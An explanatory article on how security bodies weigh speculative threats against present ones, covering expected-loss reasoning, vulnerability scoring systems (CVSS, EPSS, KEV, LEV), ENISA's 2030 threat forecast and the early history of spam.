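# How security communities have ranked speculative future threats against present ones

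## What it means to rank a threat that has not happened yet

Computer security is the work of protecting computers, networks and data from attack and failure. Much of it deals with present threats, the kinds of attack or failure that already cause measurable losses, such as criminals stealing card numbers or locking up a hospital's files. Specialists also worry about speculative threats, which people argue are possible but which have not yet caused significant losses. Work on both draws on the same money and engineers, so an organisation that prepares for speculative threats usually has to tolerate some present harm.

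Several communities have to weigh future threats against present ones, and each sees a different part of the problem. Incident responders, whom companies call when an intruder has already broken in, work on present threats. Cryptographers design ciphers and try to break them on paper, sometimes decades before an attacker could do so in practice. Standards bodies write rules that others take years to adopt. Government agencies are responsible for power grids and military networks, where one failure could matter more than years of petty fraud. Security vendors sell the defences, which gives them good data on attacks and a commercial interest in raising alarm.

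Security communities all work within a budget. *Incentives for Improving Cybersecurity in the Private Sector*, Gordon's 2007 testimony to a committee of the US Congress, described security as competing with new products, research and staff benefits for finite resources. In interviews with senior executives for *Reducing the Challenges to Making Cybersecurity Investments in the Private Sector* (Gordon, Loeb and colleagues, 2015), security's share of the IT budget ranged from 3 to 12 per cent.

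### Forecast and ranking

Ranking a speculative threat means deciding what to do about it now, including how much money and staff to give it and what deadlines to set. This is easy to confuse with forecasting, which estimates whether the harm will come, when, and how bad it will be. People can agree on a forecast and still rank the threat differently, because one of them has an easy repair available or has less to lose.

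The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US agency that publishes much of the field's official guidance, treats assessing a risk and responding to it as separate steps in its *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments* (2012). Every likelihood in the guide refers to a stated period, such as the next six months or the next year. When several risks score about the same, NIST tells leaders to compare the immediate and future impact of each. It leaves them to decide, without a formula, whether a pressing need today justifies endangering what the organisation can do later.

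The usual starting point is expected loss, the probability of a harm multiplied by the damage it would do. A 10 per cent chance of losing $1 million is an expected loss of $100,000. Most of the executives whom Gordon and colleagues interviewed expressed risk this way. But NIST warns in its 2025 guidance on prioritising cybersecurity risk that the risks with the greatest expected loss may not be the highest priorities, because reputation, a pending merger or a chance to build a team's confidence can change the order.

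A more basic reason is that expected loss measures how bad a threat is, not how much spending would reduce it. Gordon put the benefit of a defence as the potential loss multiplied by the fall in its probability, so a defence that doesn't make a threat less likely justifies no spending, however bad the threat is. Gordon and Loeb's *The Economics of Information Security Investment* had already made a related point in 2002, that a firm should not necessarily spend most on its most vulnerable information, because that information may cost too much to protect. For speculative threats, timing matters too, so this year's budget depends on how much the organisation gains by acting now instead of later.

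### An example with invented numbers

Suppose a company can afford to start one new security project this year and another next year. Fraud costs it $2 million a year, and an anti-fraud project would end those losses as soon as it started. Researchers have also described an attack that nobody has carried out. It has a 5 per cent chance of becoming practical in exactly five years. If it does, criminals will use it at once, and the company will lose $100 million unless it has the right defence. Without that defence, the expected loss is $5 million.

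If the defence against the new attack takes a month to install, putting it off until next year costs nothing, because the company would still finish almost four years early. Putting off the anti-fraud project costs $2 million, so that project goes first, even though the new attack could do fifty times as much damage as a year of fraud.

Now suppose the defence takes five years because the company must replace equipment in every branch. If work starts today, it will end just in time, but a year's delay would mean finishing a year after the loss. The delay therefore costs 5 per cent of $100 million, or $5 million, so the new attack ranks first.

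| | Fraud | New attack, one-month repair | New attack, five-year repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected loss without a defence | $2 million a year | $5 million, once | $5 million, once |
| Expected cost of starting a year late | $2 million | $0 | $5 million |

The forecast did not change between the last two columns. Only the lead time did, meaning how long a defence takes to build and put in place. An argument that action must start now, because waiting would make it too late or much costlier, is an urgency claim, and it needs a lead time as well as a frightening forecast. (Cryptographers have a compact version for secret data, known as Mosca's inequality.)

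The ranking still depends on the forecast. At a 1 per cent chance, the year's delay would cost $1 million and fraud would go first again; the order flips at 2 per cent. A longer lead time does not always make a threat more urgent. A defence that took ten years would arrive five years after the loss and prevent none of it, so the company would do better to spend on limiting the damage. The sums also count an expected loss of $5 million the same as a certain one, but a single $100 million loss might close the company. Gordon noted that reducing the spread of possible losses can be worth paying for separately from reducing their average.

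### When waiting is the better choice

If the repair takes one month, waiting saves money on average. Suppose the repair costs $1 million and the company will know a month ahead whether the attack works. If it waits, it has only a one in twenty chance of having to pay for the repair, so its expected cost is $50,000.

Gordon and colleagues work through a similar case, in which a firm can hire consultants for a non-refundable $1 million. The consultants would prevent losses of either $40,000 or $200,000 a month, with equal odds, and the firm would learn which after one month. Hiring them today brings an expected net saving of $440,000 over the year. Waiting a month raises that to $600,000, because the firm then hires only if the higher figure is correct. Economists call this kind of gain quasi-option value, which the OECD defines as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible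 commitment. The chief security officer in the example still wants to hire at once, because the security officer answers for breaches, but the finance chief refuses.

Böhme and Moore (2010) reached a similar result with a model of repeated attacks. Their defender faces 25 possible attacks and is unsure which is cheapest to carry out. The attacker knows, and always uses the cheapest one the defender has not blocked. Under moderate uncertainty, a defender with only one chance to invest does best to block 12 attacks in advance. A defender who can patch after each round does best to block 9 and wait for attacks to reveal which others need blocking. Attacks succeed in about 6 per cent of rounds under the second strategy, compared with 2 per cent under the first, but the return on security spending rises from 31 to 53 per cent, so it can be sensible to accept some breaches.

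How far that applies to speculative threats depends on how much it costs to learn about them. In Böhme and Moore's figures, a successful attack costs $25,000 on an asset worth $1 million. In the consultants' case, the month of waiting costs at most $200,000. In both, the defender learns cheaply and can respond quickly. The company with the five-year repair can do neither, because only the $100 million loss itself would settle the question. Böhme and Moore also found that large up-front costs push a moderately uncertain defender back towards investing early. They left out the harm that one firm's weak security does to others.

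Firms do wait in practice, whether or not they have made the calculations. The retailer Target discovered a major breach in December 2013, and afterwards told investors that it would speed up a $100 million move to chip-enabled cards and card readers. It had already planned that investment, but the breach made it a higher priority.

### Judging a ranking afterwards

Judging a ranking by how events turned out can mislead unless four outcomes are kept apart. In the first, a correct warning leads people to prepare, and they suffer little or no harm. The second is a neglected warning, which was correct but received little priority before the harm arrived. Day and Dennis, in *How Firms Can Overcome the Paradox of Preparedness*, think this is what usually happens to a credible warning with an uncertain date. The third is a false alarm, a warning that received high priority although the harm would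 not have come even without preparation. The fourth is a threat that nobody foresaw. British banks came close to this when they introduced cards with chips and PINs. They correctly expected fraud with lost and stolen cards to fall at home, but according to Böhme and Moore they did not foresee how quickly criminals would move to foreign cash machines and to purchases made without the card present.

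None of these outcomes shows by itself whether the ranking was reasonable. The company with the five-year repair was right to put the new attack first, even though the attack had only a one in twenty chance of becoming practical. If it never does, the company will have let fraud run for another year, at a cost of $2 million, with no visible benefit. An organisation that ranks unlikely disasters sensibly should expect that most of the disasters it prepares for will not happen. By the same reasoning, some neglected warnings were reasonable to neglect.

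The fair test of a ranking is what people could have known when they made it. *The hidden asymmetry in personal preparedness*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, applies this test to individuals, from the viewpoint of a reasonably informed non-expert who does not yet know the outcome. The Year 2000 problem, the fear that software storing years as two digits would fail when 1999 ended, shows why this matters. Before the date arrived, a column in Communications of the ACM pointed out that the US government's success rates were based on agencies' own reports, and that testing systems separately could not show how they would behave when connected. Anyone judging the spending has to start from that uncertainty, whatever happened on 1 January 2000.

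This standard can become an excuse, since anyone whose prediction fails can say it was a one-in-twenty risk that did not occur. Writing the forecast down beforehand, with a probability and a date, protects against this. *Unfalsifiability of security claims* (Herley, 2016) showed that a prediction with no time limit can come true but can never be proved false. Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, had used a six-character lowercase password at a large online retailer for fifteen years without incident, but that record does not refute the claim that somebody will one day guess it.

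### The preparedness paradox

Even when a forecast has a date, the outcome can mislead, because successful preparation removes the evidence that it was needed. This is known as the preparedness paradox. (Day and Dennis use nearly the same phrase for a different problem, the failure to respond to warnings at all.) Gordon described the effect in security budgets, where nobody can observe the losses that a defence prevents, so better security leaves less evidence of its value. One reader of the LessWrong essay concluded that people appreciate early action only when it partly fails.

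The paradox protects bad forecasters as well as good ones. Quiet Babylon's *Averting Disaster*, a blog essay looking back on the Year 2000 problem, observes that an overblown response and a successful one look almost the same afterwards. It compares the problem to tiger repellent, whose seller can always point to the absence of tigers. When a predicted disaster does not happen, that is therefore weak evidence for or against the forecast.

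Better evidence comes from organisations that did not prepare. If some chose to fix on failure, repairing a system only when it broke, their losses give a rough idea of what those that prepared avoided. Faults that engineers found in testing also help, if someone recorded how serious they would have been in use. Comparisons between organisations are usually biased, because those that skip preparation often have the least to lose.

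### The selection problem

The famous cases in history are not a random sample of warnings. Day and Dennis use the example of Bill Gates's 2015 talk, which warned that the world was not ready for a pandemic. People still cite that talk because a pandemic came. Otherwise, it would probably be as obscure as the many other talks that warned of other threats.

The four outcomes above also leave out a fifth, in which somebody issues a warning, nobody acts, and no harm follows. This may well be the most common case, but it leaves almost no record. Successful prevention is nearly as hard to find. Gordon and colleagues wrote detailed case studies of four companies, Target, Neiman Marcus, RSA and JPMorgan Chase, all of which had suffered major breaches. They found that firms disclose very little about their security until a serious breach occurs, after which congressional hearings and company filings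 provide the detail.

The well-known episodes cannot show how often security warnings prove right. They include too many warnings that came true, because people search for those after a disaster, and too many spectacular false alarms. A sounder method would follow every warning from one conference in one year to its outcome. Individual episodes are better evidence of what people knew at the time, how long the defence took, and whether the priority they gave it made sense. The six below differ in how much anyone knew in advance about when the threat would arrive.

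| Episode | Dates | Timing, as people saw it beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Spam (unsolicited bulk email) | Warning in 1975; mass problem from the 1990s | No date |
| Ransomware (software that locks a victim's files for payment) | Described in 1996; widespread after 2013 | No date |
| Catastrophic cyberattack | Warnings from the early 1990s onward | No agreed date |
| Year 2000 problem | Main repairs in the late 1990s | Fixed: 1 January 2000 |
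| Post-quantum cryptography (encryption meant to resist quantum computers) | Preparation from 2016, still under way in 2026 | A wide range of estimates |
| Harms from AI | Warnings and present harms, to December 2026 | Disputed |

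## How security bodies score present attacks and future threats

Much of security teams' week-to-week ranking concerns vulnerabilities, which are flaws in software or hardware that an attacker could exploit. A shared list, Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), gives each publicly known flaw an identifier, and it held about 260,000 of them in December 2024. Mell and Spring (2025) point out in *Likely Exploited Vulnerabilities* that companies fix only about 16 per cent of their open flaws in a month, partly because they have to test each patch against their own software first. Attackers use only about 5 per cent of flaws, so the work would be manageable if anyone knew in advance which ones.

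### Four ways to score a flaw

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates severity from 0 to 10. FIRST, a non-profit organisation that supports incident response teams, maintains it. An analyst answers four questions about how hard the attack is: whether it works over a network, whether it needs unusual conditions, what privileges the attacker must already hold, and whether a user has to do something such as open a file. Three more questions cover the damage to confidentiality, integrity and availability, and a last one asks whether the damage can spread beyond the flawed component. Each answer has a fixed numerical weight. If the damage cannot spread, version 3.1 combines the weights as follows:

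- Exploitability = 8.22 × attack vector × complexity × privileges × user interaction
- Impact = 6.42 × [1 − (1 − confidentiality) × (1 − integrity) × (1 − availability)]
- Score = exploitability + impact, rounded up to one decimal place, with a maximum of 10

A flaw that anyone on the internet can use to take over a machine scores 9.8. Its four exploitability weights (0.85, 0.77, 0.85 and 0.85) give 3.9, and its three damage weights (0.56 each) give 5.9. If the victim has to click on something, the last exploitability weight falls to 0.62 and the score to 8.8. The US National Vulnerability Database's *Vulnerability Metrics* labels scores from 7.0 to 8.9 "high" and those from 9.0 "critical".

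This calculation does not estimate whether anyone will attack. CVSS has optional metrics for current threats and for the user's own systems, but the database does not supply them, so most people see only the base score. Rapid7 (2023), a security vendor, reads the newest version's specification as a warning against using that score alone to assess risk. CERT/CC (2022), the vulnerability coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University, objects that the answers are only rankings ("high" is worse than "low") and that nothing justifies multiplying them as if they were measurements. People also disagree about the answers, and the same person's answers can change. *When Cyber Scoring Systems Diverge* (Hellsten, Herttuainen and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey of 196 professional users in which the same person sometimes rated the same flaw differently on a later occasion.

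FIRST also publishes the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS), which uses a machine-learning model to estimate the probability that somebody will try to exploit a flaw in the next 30 days. *Enhancing Vulnerability Prioritization* (Jacobs, Romanosky and colleagues, 2023) describes the third version, which used 1,477 variables for each flaw, including its age, its vendor, the CVSS answers, mentions on Twitter and whether anyone had published working attack code. Sensors on customers' networks recorded which flaws attackers tried to exploit each day, and the model learned which characteristics went with those attempts. The first version forecast a full year ahead, which users found impractical because they decide what to patch about once a month.

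EPSS counts attempted attacks, whether or not they succeed. Its designers left the sensors' record of past attacks out of the model's inputs because, in trials, including it made the model give low scores to every flaw without a recorded attack. As a result, a flaw that criminals already use can have a low score, and FIRST tells users to let evidence of actual exploitation override EPSS.

The Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalogue collects that evidence. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) adds a flaw if attackers have used it, it has a CVE identifier, it matters to government or critical infrastructure, and a fix or workaround exists. A flaw is either listed or not, and each listed flaw has a deadline that federal civilian agencies must meet. KEV is the only one of the four tools that sets priorities as well as informing them.

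In June 2026, CISA (2026) replaced the directive behind those deadlines with one that tells agencies to fix high-risk flaws fast and put off the rest. ExecutiveGov lists its four criteria: whether the machine is exposed to the public, whether the flaw is in KEV, whether an attacker can automate the whole attack, and how much control a successful attacker gains. They do not include CVSS scores. *Security Check-in Quick Hits* (Trent, 2026) reports that CISA added four flaws to KEV on 20 November, three scored 9.8 on CVSS and one scored 6.5, and gave agencies three days to fix all of them.

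KEV covers only what somebody has noticed and CISA considers relevant. Mell and Spring, writing for NIST and CISA, proposed a way to estimate what it misses, which they call Likely Exploited Vulnerabilities (LEV). It takes a flaw's past EPSS scores, one for each 30-day period since publication, and works out the chance that at least one of those periods saw an attack:

LEV ≥ 1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ)

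A flaw can have a high LEV even if its EPSS scores were always low, because LEV combines scores from many periods. One flaw in a WordPress plugin never had an EPSS score above 0.16 in the twenty periods that Mell and Spring used, but its LEV was 0.70. The result is a lower bound, because EPSS scores are too low for flaws that attackers have already used. It can also be too high, since the multiplication may amplify any error that the monthly scores share. Mell and Spring say that the margin of error is unknown and that they need private data on attacks to measure it.

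### Three invented flaws

Suppose a company has three unfixed flaws. Flaw A lets anyone on the internet take over a server, but no attack code exists. Flaw B does the same damage but only if a user clicks on something, and somebody published attack code for this flaw last week. Flaw C is two years old and lets an attacker read and alter some data. CISA has listed it as exploited.

Vulnerabilities A and B are both 60 days old. A's EPSS score has stayed at 2 per cent. B's was 1 per cent at the start of each 30-day period and has just risen to 40 per cent. Vulnerability C has scored 5 per cent in each of 24 periods, so its LEV is 1 − 0.95²⁴, or 71 per cent.

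| Tool | Flaw A | Flaw B | Flaw C | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVSS | 9.8 | 8.8 | 6.5 | A, B, C |
| EPSS | 2% | 40% | 5% | B, C, A |
| KEV | Not listed | Not listed | Listed | C, then A and B tied |
| LEV | 4% | 2% | 71% | C, A, B |

Each flaw ranks first under at least one tool and last under another. Mell and Spring suggest taking the highest of the three probabilities, with a KEV listing counting as 100 per cent, which puts C first, then B, then A. That order is reasonable for a company that cares mainly about being attacked at all. If A is on the payroll server, the company may still want to fix it first, because the probabilities in the table don't account for how important the affected server is.

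The rankings of real flaws shift in the same way. *Ties at the Top* (Martinuz and Ceravolo, 2026) follows a flaw published on 19 December 2025. A week later, it had a CVSS score of 9.9 from an outside provider and an EPSS score of 3.5 per cent. After 30 days, the US database had scored it at 8.8, too low for the top 5 per cent by CVSS, while its EPSS score had risen to 64 per cent. CISA listed it in March.

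### How well the scores predict attacks

Tests of these tools usually report coverage, the share of attacked flaws that a strategy would have fixed, and efficiency, the share of fixed flaws that attackers went on to use. A strategy of fixing every flaw has full coverage but very low efficiency.

In the largest detailed test, Jacobs and colleagues, who built EPSS, scored 192,035 flaws as they stood on 1 December 2022 and then counted attempted attacks over the next 30 days.

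| Strategy | Share of all flaws to fix | Coverage | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVSS 9.1 or higher | about 15% | 33.5% | 6.1% |
| EPSS, same effort | about 15% | 90.4% | 24.1% |
| EPSS of 36% or higher | 3.5% | 67.8% | 78.5% |
| Everything in KEV | 0.5% | 5.9% | 53.2% |

To reach about 82 per cent coverage, a team using CVSS had to fix 110,000 flaws, and a team using EPSS fewer than 14,000. KEV's coverage was very low, but it could not have exceeded about 11 per cent, because the catalogue had only 866 entries and the sensors detected attempts against almost 8,000 flaws that month. Some of those attempts came from researchers scanning the internet rather than from criminals, though Jacobs and colleagues doubt that many did.

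Later versions of EPSS have kept their lead over CVSS, again by their makers' measurements. Empirical Security's *Introducing EPSS v4* found that fixing every flaw rated CVSS 7 or above meant fixing half of all flaws to cover 74.6 per cent of the exploited ones. EPSS could roughly match that coverage by fixing 6 per cent of all flaws. The company, which sells support for EPSS, released a fifth version in June 2026. Its *EPSS V5 Is Here* reports that the new model scores 0.633 on the company's accuracy measure, up from 0.514 for the old one. Random guessing scores about 0.025 on that measure, and a perfect model scores 1.

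Outsiders have set harder tests, and the tools have done worse on them. Martinuz and Ceravolo took 38,368 flaws published in 2025, used EPSS and CVSS to select 5 per cent each 30 days after publication, and checked which flaws CISA added to KEV over the following 180 days. CISA added 40, of which EPSS had selected 16 and CVSS 5. Among 15,141 flaws from the first quarter of 2026, CVSS selected 4 of the 11 that CISA added and EPSS selected 3. In both periods, more than half of the flaws added to KEV were selected by neither tool.

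The 2026 reversal means little because it rests on only 11 cases and depends on how the test broke ties. CVSS has only 101 possible scores, and 1,434 of those flaws tied at 9.8 for 589 places. Martinuz and Ceravolo gave the places to the oldest flaws. A different rule could have given CVSS anywhere from 1 to 5 catches. EPSS's 2025 lead holds however the ties are broken.

Coverage fell from 90 per cent to 40 partly because the budget was smaller, but probably more because the two studies measured different things. Jacobs and colleagues counted every attempt on every flaw, including old ones that attackers had been using for years. Martinuz and Ceravolo removed flaws already in KEV and asked which new ones would be added. EPSS is much worse at this second task, which is closer to forecasting.

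*Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (Koscinski, Nelson and colleagues, 2025) is harsher still. It found that only 19.9 per cent of 1,226 KEV entries had ever had an EPSS score of 50 per cent or more before listing, and another 22.4 per cent had no score at all. The missing scores are a failing, but the 50 per cent bar is too strict. If a thousand flaws each have a 2 per cent chance of being attacked, about twenty will be, and a perfect forecaster would have scored each of them at only 2 per cent. The study also found that CVSS gave high scores to 12 of 13 exploited Microsoft flaws, but CVSS put more than half of all 600 flaws in the sample into its top three bands.

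### The time between disclosure and attack

These forecasts are useful only if defenders have time to act on them. Mandiant, Google's incident response business, found that the average time between a patch and the first known attack fell from 63 days in 2018 and 2019 to 32 days in 2021 and 2022, and to 5 days in 2023.

The counts in *Ties at the Top* give a rough idea of what has happened since. Of the flaws published between mid-March and December 2025, 132 entered KEV within 210 days, 70 of them in the first week. For the first quarter of 2026, 27 of 44 were listed in the first week. Attackers were faster than these figures suggest, because CISA lists a flaw after the first attack. By the 30th day, when Martinuz and Ceravolo's test begins, CISA had already listed about 70 per cent of the 2025 group and 75 per cent of the 2026 group, so the test's forecasts cover only the minority that were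 listed later.

CISA's deadlines have shortened too. In early 2025 agencies usually had about two weeks to fix a KEV entry, but in November 2026 they got three days. In between, the developers of Node.js, software that runs many web servers, disclosed a flaw and released a fix on 21 October 2026. Rojas (2026) reported in *CISA sets November 10 deadline for high-severity Node.js flaw* that by 6 November CISA had confirmed attacks and given agencies until the 10th. A company that patches monthly could easily have missed that deadline.

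### Attacks that nobody has seen

None of the four tools can flag a kind of attack that has never happened. KEV lists only vulnerabilities that are known to have been exploited, and EPSS learns from data on past exploitation.

The sensors mostly work from signatures, which are descriptions of known attacks that somebody has to write. An attack without a signature triggers no alert, so the training data records the flaw as not attacked. CERT/CC estimated in 2022 that only about 10 per cent of flaws with a CVE identifier had a signature. EPSS can still give a high score to a flaw without one if it resembles flaws that attackers have used, but a new kind of attack has no earlier examples to resemble. Jacobs and colleagues also removed or merged rare characteristics before training, cutting 28,724 variables to 1,477 and grouping types of weakness that appeared in fewer than ten flaws.

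A flaw without an entry on the CVE list gets no score. On 5 October 2026, Empirical Security counted at least 1,983 public flaws with no CVE entry. Badly configured systems never get a CVE identifier. Ransomware is a way of making money from a break-in, so scoring individual flaws would not have raised its priority before it became common.

Industrial equipment is a milder case of the same problem. The sensors sit mainly on ordinary office networks, and criminals find it hard to make money from attacking substations, so flaws in power equipment get very low EPSS scores. Hellsten and colleagues tested the tools on a reconstruction of the Ukrainian power network that attackers hit in 2015 and found that the tools disagreed strongly. To make EPSS more useful for such equipment, they extended its window to a year by assuming that the monthly probability stays constant, which turns 1 per cent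 a month into about 11.5 per cent a year. This helps with rare attacks, but not with kinds of attack the model has never seen, because there is no evidence behind the monthly probability.

This hardly matters for monthly patching, but it matters a great deal for the company with the five-year repair in the previous section, which must decide long before any sensor could record an attack. Public bodies assess threats like that by asking people for their judgment.

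### ENISA's list for 2030

The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, spent eight months in 2022 forecasting the main threats of 2030. It consulted its own group of foresight experts, the network of national incident response teams, and officials who coordinate the EU's response to large cyber crises. They gathered political, economic, social, technological, legal and environmental trends, used them to build scenarios set in 2030, and identified 21 threats from those scenarios. ENISA then ranked the threats by likelihood and impact, and revised the list in 2024.

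| Threat | Rank in first list | Rank in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers tampering with shared software components | 1 | 1 |
| Disinformation campaigns | 2 | 7 |
| Digital surveillance and loss of privacy | 3 | 5 |
| Human error and old systems in industrial networks | 4 | 3 |
| Targeted attacks using data from smart devices | 5 | Outside top ten |
| Poor oversight of space infrastructure | 6 | Outside top ten |
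| Hybrid attacks combining several methods | 7 | 8 |
| Shortage of skilled staff | 8 | 2 |
| Cross-border service providers as single points of failure | 9 | 6 |
| Abuse of AI | 10 | 9 |
| Unpatched and out-of-date systems | Outside top ten | 4 |
| Natural disasters damaging digital infrastructure | Outside top ten | 10 |

The top of the list has held up well so far. In September 2025 a self-spreading worm infected hundreds of packages on npm, the main public library of JavaScript code, almost exactly the threat ENISA put first. A month later a fault at Amazon's cloud business knocked out services in many countries, the kind of failure covered by the entry on single points of failure. Unpatched systems also look like a good addition. KBY Technologies' *CISA KEV 2026* (2026) counted 324 new KEV entries in 2026 up to 27 November, against 224 in 2025, though better detection may explain some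 of the rise.

This evidence gives little reason to credit ENISA with foresight. Attackers had already tampered with widely used software in the SolarWinds break-in of 2020, and employers had complained about the shortage of security staff for years, so the experts were predicting that present threats would continue. The more speculative entries did worse in the agency's own revision, which dropped space infrastructure and smart-device data from the top ten within two years.

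AI's ninth place on the list looks too low. By June 2026 the AI company Anthropic was recommending EPSS to help security teams deal with many newly found flaws, according to Empirical Security, which had an obvious interest in saying so. But it is hard to say whether ninth place was a bad judgement in 2024, because the list ranks threats without giving checkable probabilities. It also sets no budgets or deadlines, so a government could accept all of it without changing anything. Attacks using quantum computers were among the original 21 threats but outside the top ten. Cryptographers had to decide when to start replacing their ciphers, so they asked experts the more useful question of how likely a quantum computer capable of such attacks was by a given year.

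## Spam: early warnings and a late response

The first warnings about spam came some twenty years before it became a mass problem, and none included a date or a probability. Jon Postel described the underlying weakness in *On the Junk Mail Problem* (Postel, 1975). He was an engineer on the ARPANET, the US military-funded research network that preceded the internet, and the memo is number 706 in the RFC series, in which the network's designers discussed how it should work. Postel pointed out that a computer on the network could not refuse messages. It had to read everything that arrived to find the messages it wanted, so a faulty machine sending a flood of messages could use up the receiving computer's processor time and slow the network for everyone.

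Postel suggested that a computer could tell the network's switching machines to refuse messages from a particular source once the unwanted ones passed some rate. The machines could block the messages at the receiving end, after the network had carried them, or at the sending end, before they entered it. Despite the paper's title, "messages" meant any traffic, not just email. Postel was concerned with senders that were malfunctioning or "simply annoying", and did not mention advertising.

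In 1971, network mail meant sending files to a distant printer. In an earlier memo, *A Mail Box Protocol, Version-2*, Watson (1971) noted that somebody could flood a printer with garbage by accident or on purpose. Discussion had produced no satisfactory safeguard, and Watson recommended starting without one because safeguards "can be easily added later if they really prove necessary".

That claim about lead time was close to true in 1971, when the people running the network's few sites could agree on a change among themselves. If it had stayed true, waiting would have done little harm, as with the one-month repair in the invented example earlier. But a new rule for email does little good until most senders and receivers adopt it, so every new user made the repair slower.

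### From one advertisement to a business

In May 1978 Gary Thuerk, a marketer at the computer maker Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC), emailed ARPANET users on the US west coast an invitation to see its new machines. According to The Mary Sue's *Today in History*, the message went to about 400 of the network's 2,600 users. Templeton's *Reaction to the DEC Spam of 1978* reproduces the message and the replies. The mail program accepted only 320 addresses, and the rest overflowed into the body of the message.

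The Defense Communications Agency, which ran the network, called the message a flagrant violation of its rules and complained to Thuerk's boss. Thuerk told Datamation that the presentations led to $10 million to $12 million in sales over the next several years. Even if he overestimated, bulk advertising seems to have been profitable from the start. Templeton thinks the angry reaction probably kept spam away for many years.

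Mark Crispin, at Stanford, looked ahead to Dialnet, a planned system for exchanging mail over telephone lines, and could imagine junk mail there with "no way it could be prevented or stopped". Crispin's best answer was a command to delete unwanted messages. Richard Stallman, who later founded the free software movement, thought the harm from such uses of the network was clearly very small. But after seeing DEC's enormous list of addresses, Stallman conceded that the message would have been annoying.

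During the 1980s the warnings were mostly about too much well-meant mail. Peter Denning, then president of the Association for Computing Machinery, wrote in a 1982 letter titled "Electronic Junk" that designers had concentrated on helping people produce information and should now help them filter what they received. In its reading list, the later article *Email* credits Denning with foresight and recommends the exchange with critics that followed.

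Palme (1984), in *You Have 134 Unread Mail! Do You Want To Reed Them Now?*, reported that people on a Swedish message system took an average of 3.6 minutes to write a message and 0.47 minutes to read one. A message to one person therefore took far more of the sender's time than the receiver's. With eight recipients the times were about equal, and with a hundred the sender's 3.6 minutes used up 47 minutes of other people's time. Palme blamed this imbalance on systems that gave senders too much control.

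### A proposal to make senders pay

Dwork and Naor (1992), in *Pricing via Processing or Combatting Junk Mail*, proposed deterring junk mail by making the sender's computer solve a small puzzle for every message. They did so after one of them came back from a short holiday to 241 messages. They chose a puzzle over a fee because they did not want to charge money for letters between friends.

The puzzle had to be moderately hard to solve and easy to check, and solving many puzzles together could not take much less work than solving each one separately. In the simplest version, the sender's computer finds a square root modulo a large prime number, which takes roughly a thousand multiplications if the prime is 1,024 bits long. The receiver checks the answer with one multiplication. Each puzzle depends on the message, the time and the recipient, so a sender cannot reuse an answer. If a puzzle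 took ten seconds, somebody writing to a friend would hardly notice, but one computer could send only 8,640 messages a day, and a million would take almost four months.

Approved bulk senders would pay a fee to an authority with a mathematical shortcut, and people could exempt their regular correspondents. These exceptions made the scheme more practical, but the first required an authority that everyone would obey.

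In April 1994 Laurence Canter and Martha Siegel, two lawyers in Phoenix, posted an advertisement about the US green card lottery to thousands of discussion groups on Usenet, a public message network. They defended the posting and wrote a book encouraging others to do the same. Like Thuerk, they provoked fury, but by then no single agency could order everyone to stop.

### Why the warnings got little priority

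The low ranking made sense at first because the network was small, most senders worked for known institutions, and the one mass advertisement had led to a reprimand that seemed to work. Cranor and LaMacchia (1998) could still write in *Spam!* that spam in small quantities rarely posed a significant problem, although people who received a lot of it were already struggling to find their real mail.

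The designers had also built mail on trust. The system did not check that a sender's address was genuine, and many mail servers were open relays, which would pass on a message from any stranger to any address. Operators offered this as a courtesy when connections were unreliable. Spammers could use the relays to send huge mailings at somebody else's expense, and the Internet Society's *The History of Spam* (2014) dates the first such hijacking to 1997.

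The response was late mainly because the people who could have prevented spam did not bear most of its cost. Hambridge and Lunde (1999), in *DON'T SPEW*, estimated that a paper advertisement in the United States cost its sender about $1 per recipient, while a bulk email cost about a hundredth of a cent. Receivers paid for connection time, storage and larger servers. By then mail services were collapsing under spam every day, and every few months this happened to a large provider, which might then spend hundreds of thousands of dollars on new equipment. Spam had become a present threat, but no provider could change the basic rules of email alone.

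### What spammers earned

For years nobody outside the spam business knew how often spam led to a sale. Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues (2008), in *Spamalytics*, measured this by infiltrating Storm, a botnet, or network of hijacked computers. Storm's master servers sent orders through intermediate machines to the computers that mailed the spam. The researchers ran eight of these intermediates and changed the links in some of the orders, so that anyone who clicked reached a harmless copy of the advertised site, which recorded attempted purchases without collecting card details. They also added their own test addresses to the mailing lists to see which messages got past filters.

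Kanich and colleagues followed 469 million spam emails in three campaigns. According to a summary on the engineering blog High Scalability, a pharmacy campaign sent 350 million messages over 26 days and made 28 sales, or one for every 12.5 million messages. Kanich and colleagues put the going rate for hiring someone to send spam at under $80 per million messages. At that rate, the campaign would have cost far too much for so few sales.

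| | Paper advertising | Pharmacy spam, at hired rates |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of a million messages | $250,000 or more | Up to $80 |
| Responses or sales per million | 21,500 responses | 0.08 sales |
| Cost of each | $12 or more | Up to $1,000 |

The average order was only about $100, so the campaign made sense only for someone who could send spam much more cheaply than the hired rate, such as the botnet's own operators. Postconflicted's *Value of spam* (2008) quotes the researchers' conclusion that such thin margins might make spammers vulnerable to new defences. The researchers had seen about 1.5 per cent of Storm's output, and they scaled up their results to estimate revenue of about $3.5 million a year. With only 28 sales, chance alone could put the true figure anywhere from roughly $2.3 million to $5 million. Even $5 million a year is far less than the "millions and millions of dollars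 every day" that an IBM security specialist had attributed to Storm's spam, though that claim covered all of Storm's campaigns.

In *The Economics of Spam* (2012), Justin Rao and David Reiley, economists at Microsoft and Google, estimated that spam cost American firms and consumers almost $20 billion a year, while spammers and the merchants they advertised took in about $200 million worldwide. That is about $100 of harm for every dollar of revenue, and the ratio would be higher if it counted harm in other countries. The revenue figure is extrapolated from a few infiltrations, like that of the Storm botnet, so it could be far off. Even so, a defence could be well worth its cost to society when no single company had reason to pay for it.

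### Gates's forecast and the 2003 law

In January 2004 Bill Gates, then chairman of Microsoft, told the World Economic Forum in Davos that spam would be solved within two years. He described puzzles for senders' computers to solve, much like Dwork and Naor's, but put most hope in a payment that the sender would lose if the recipient judged the message to be spam.

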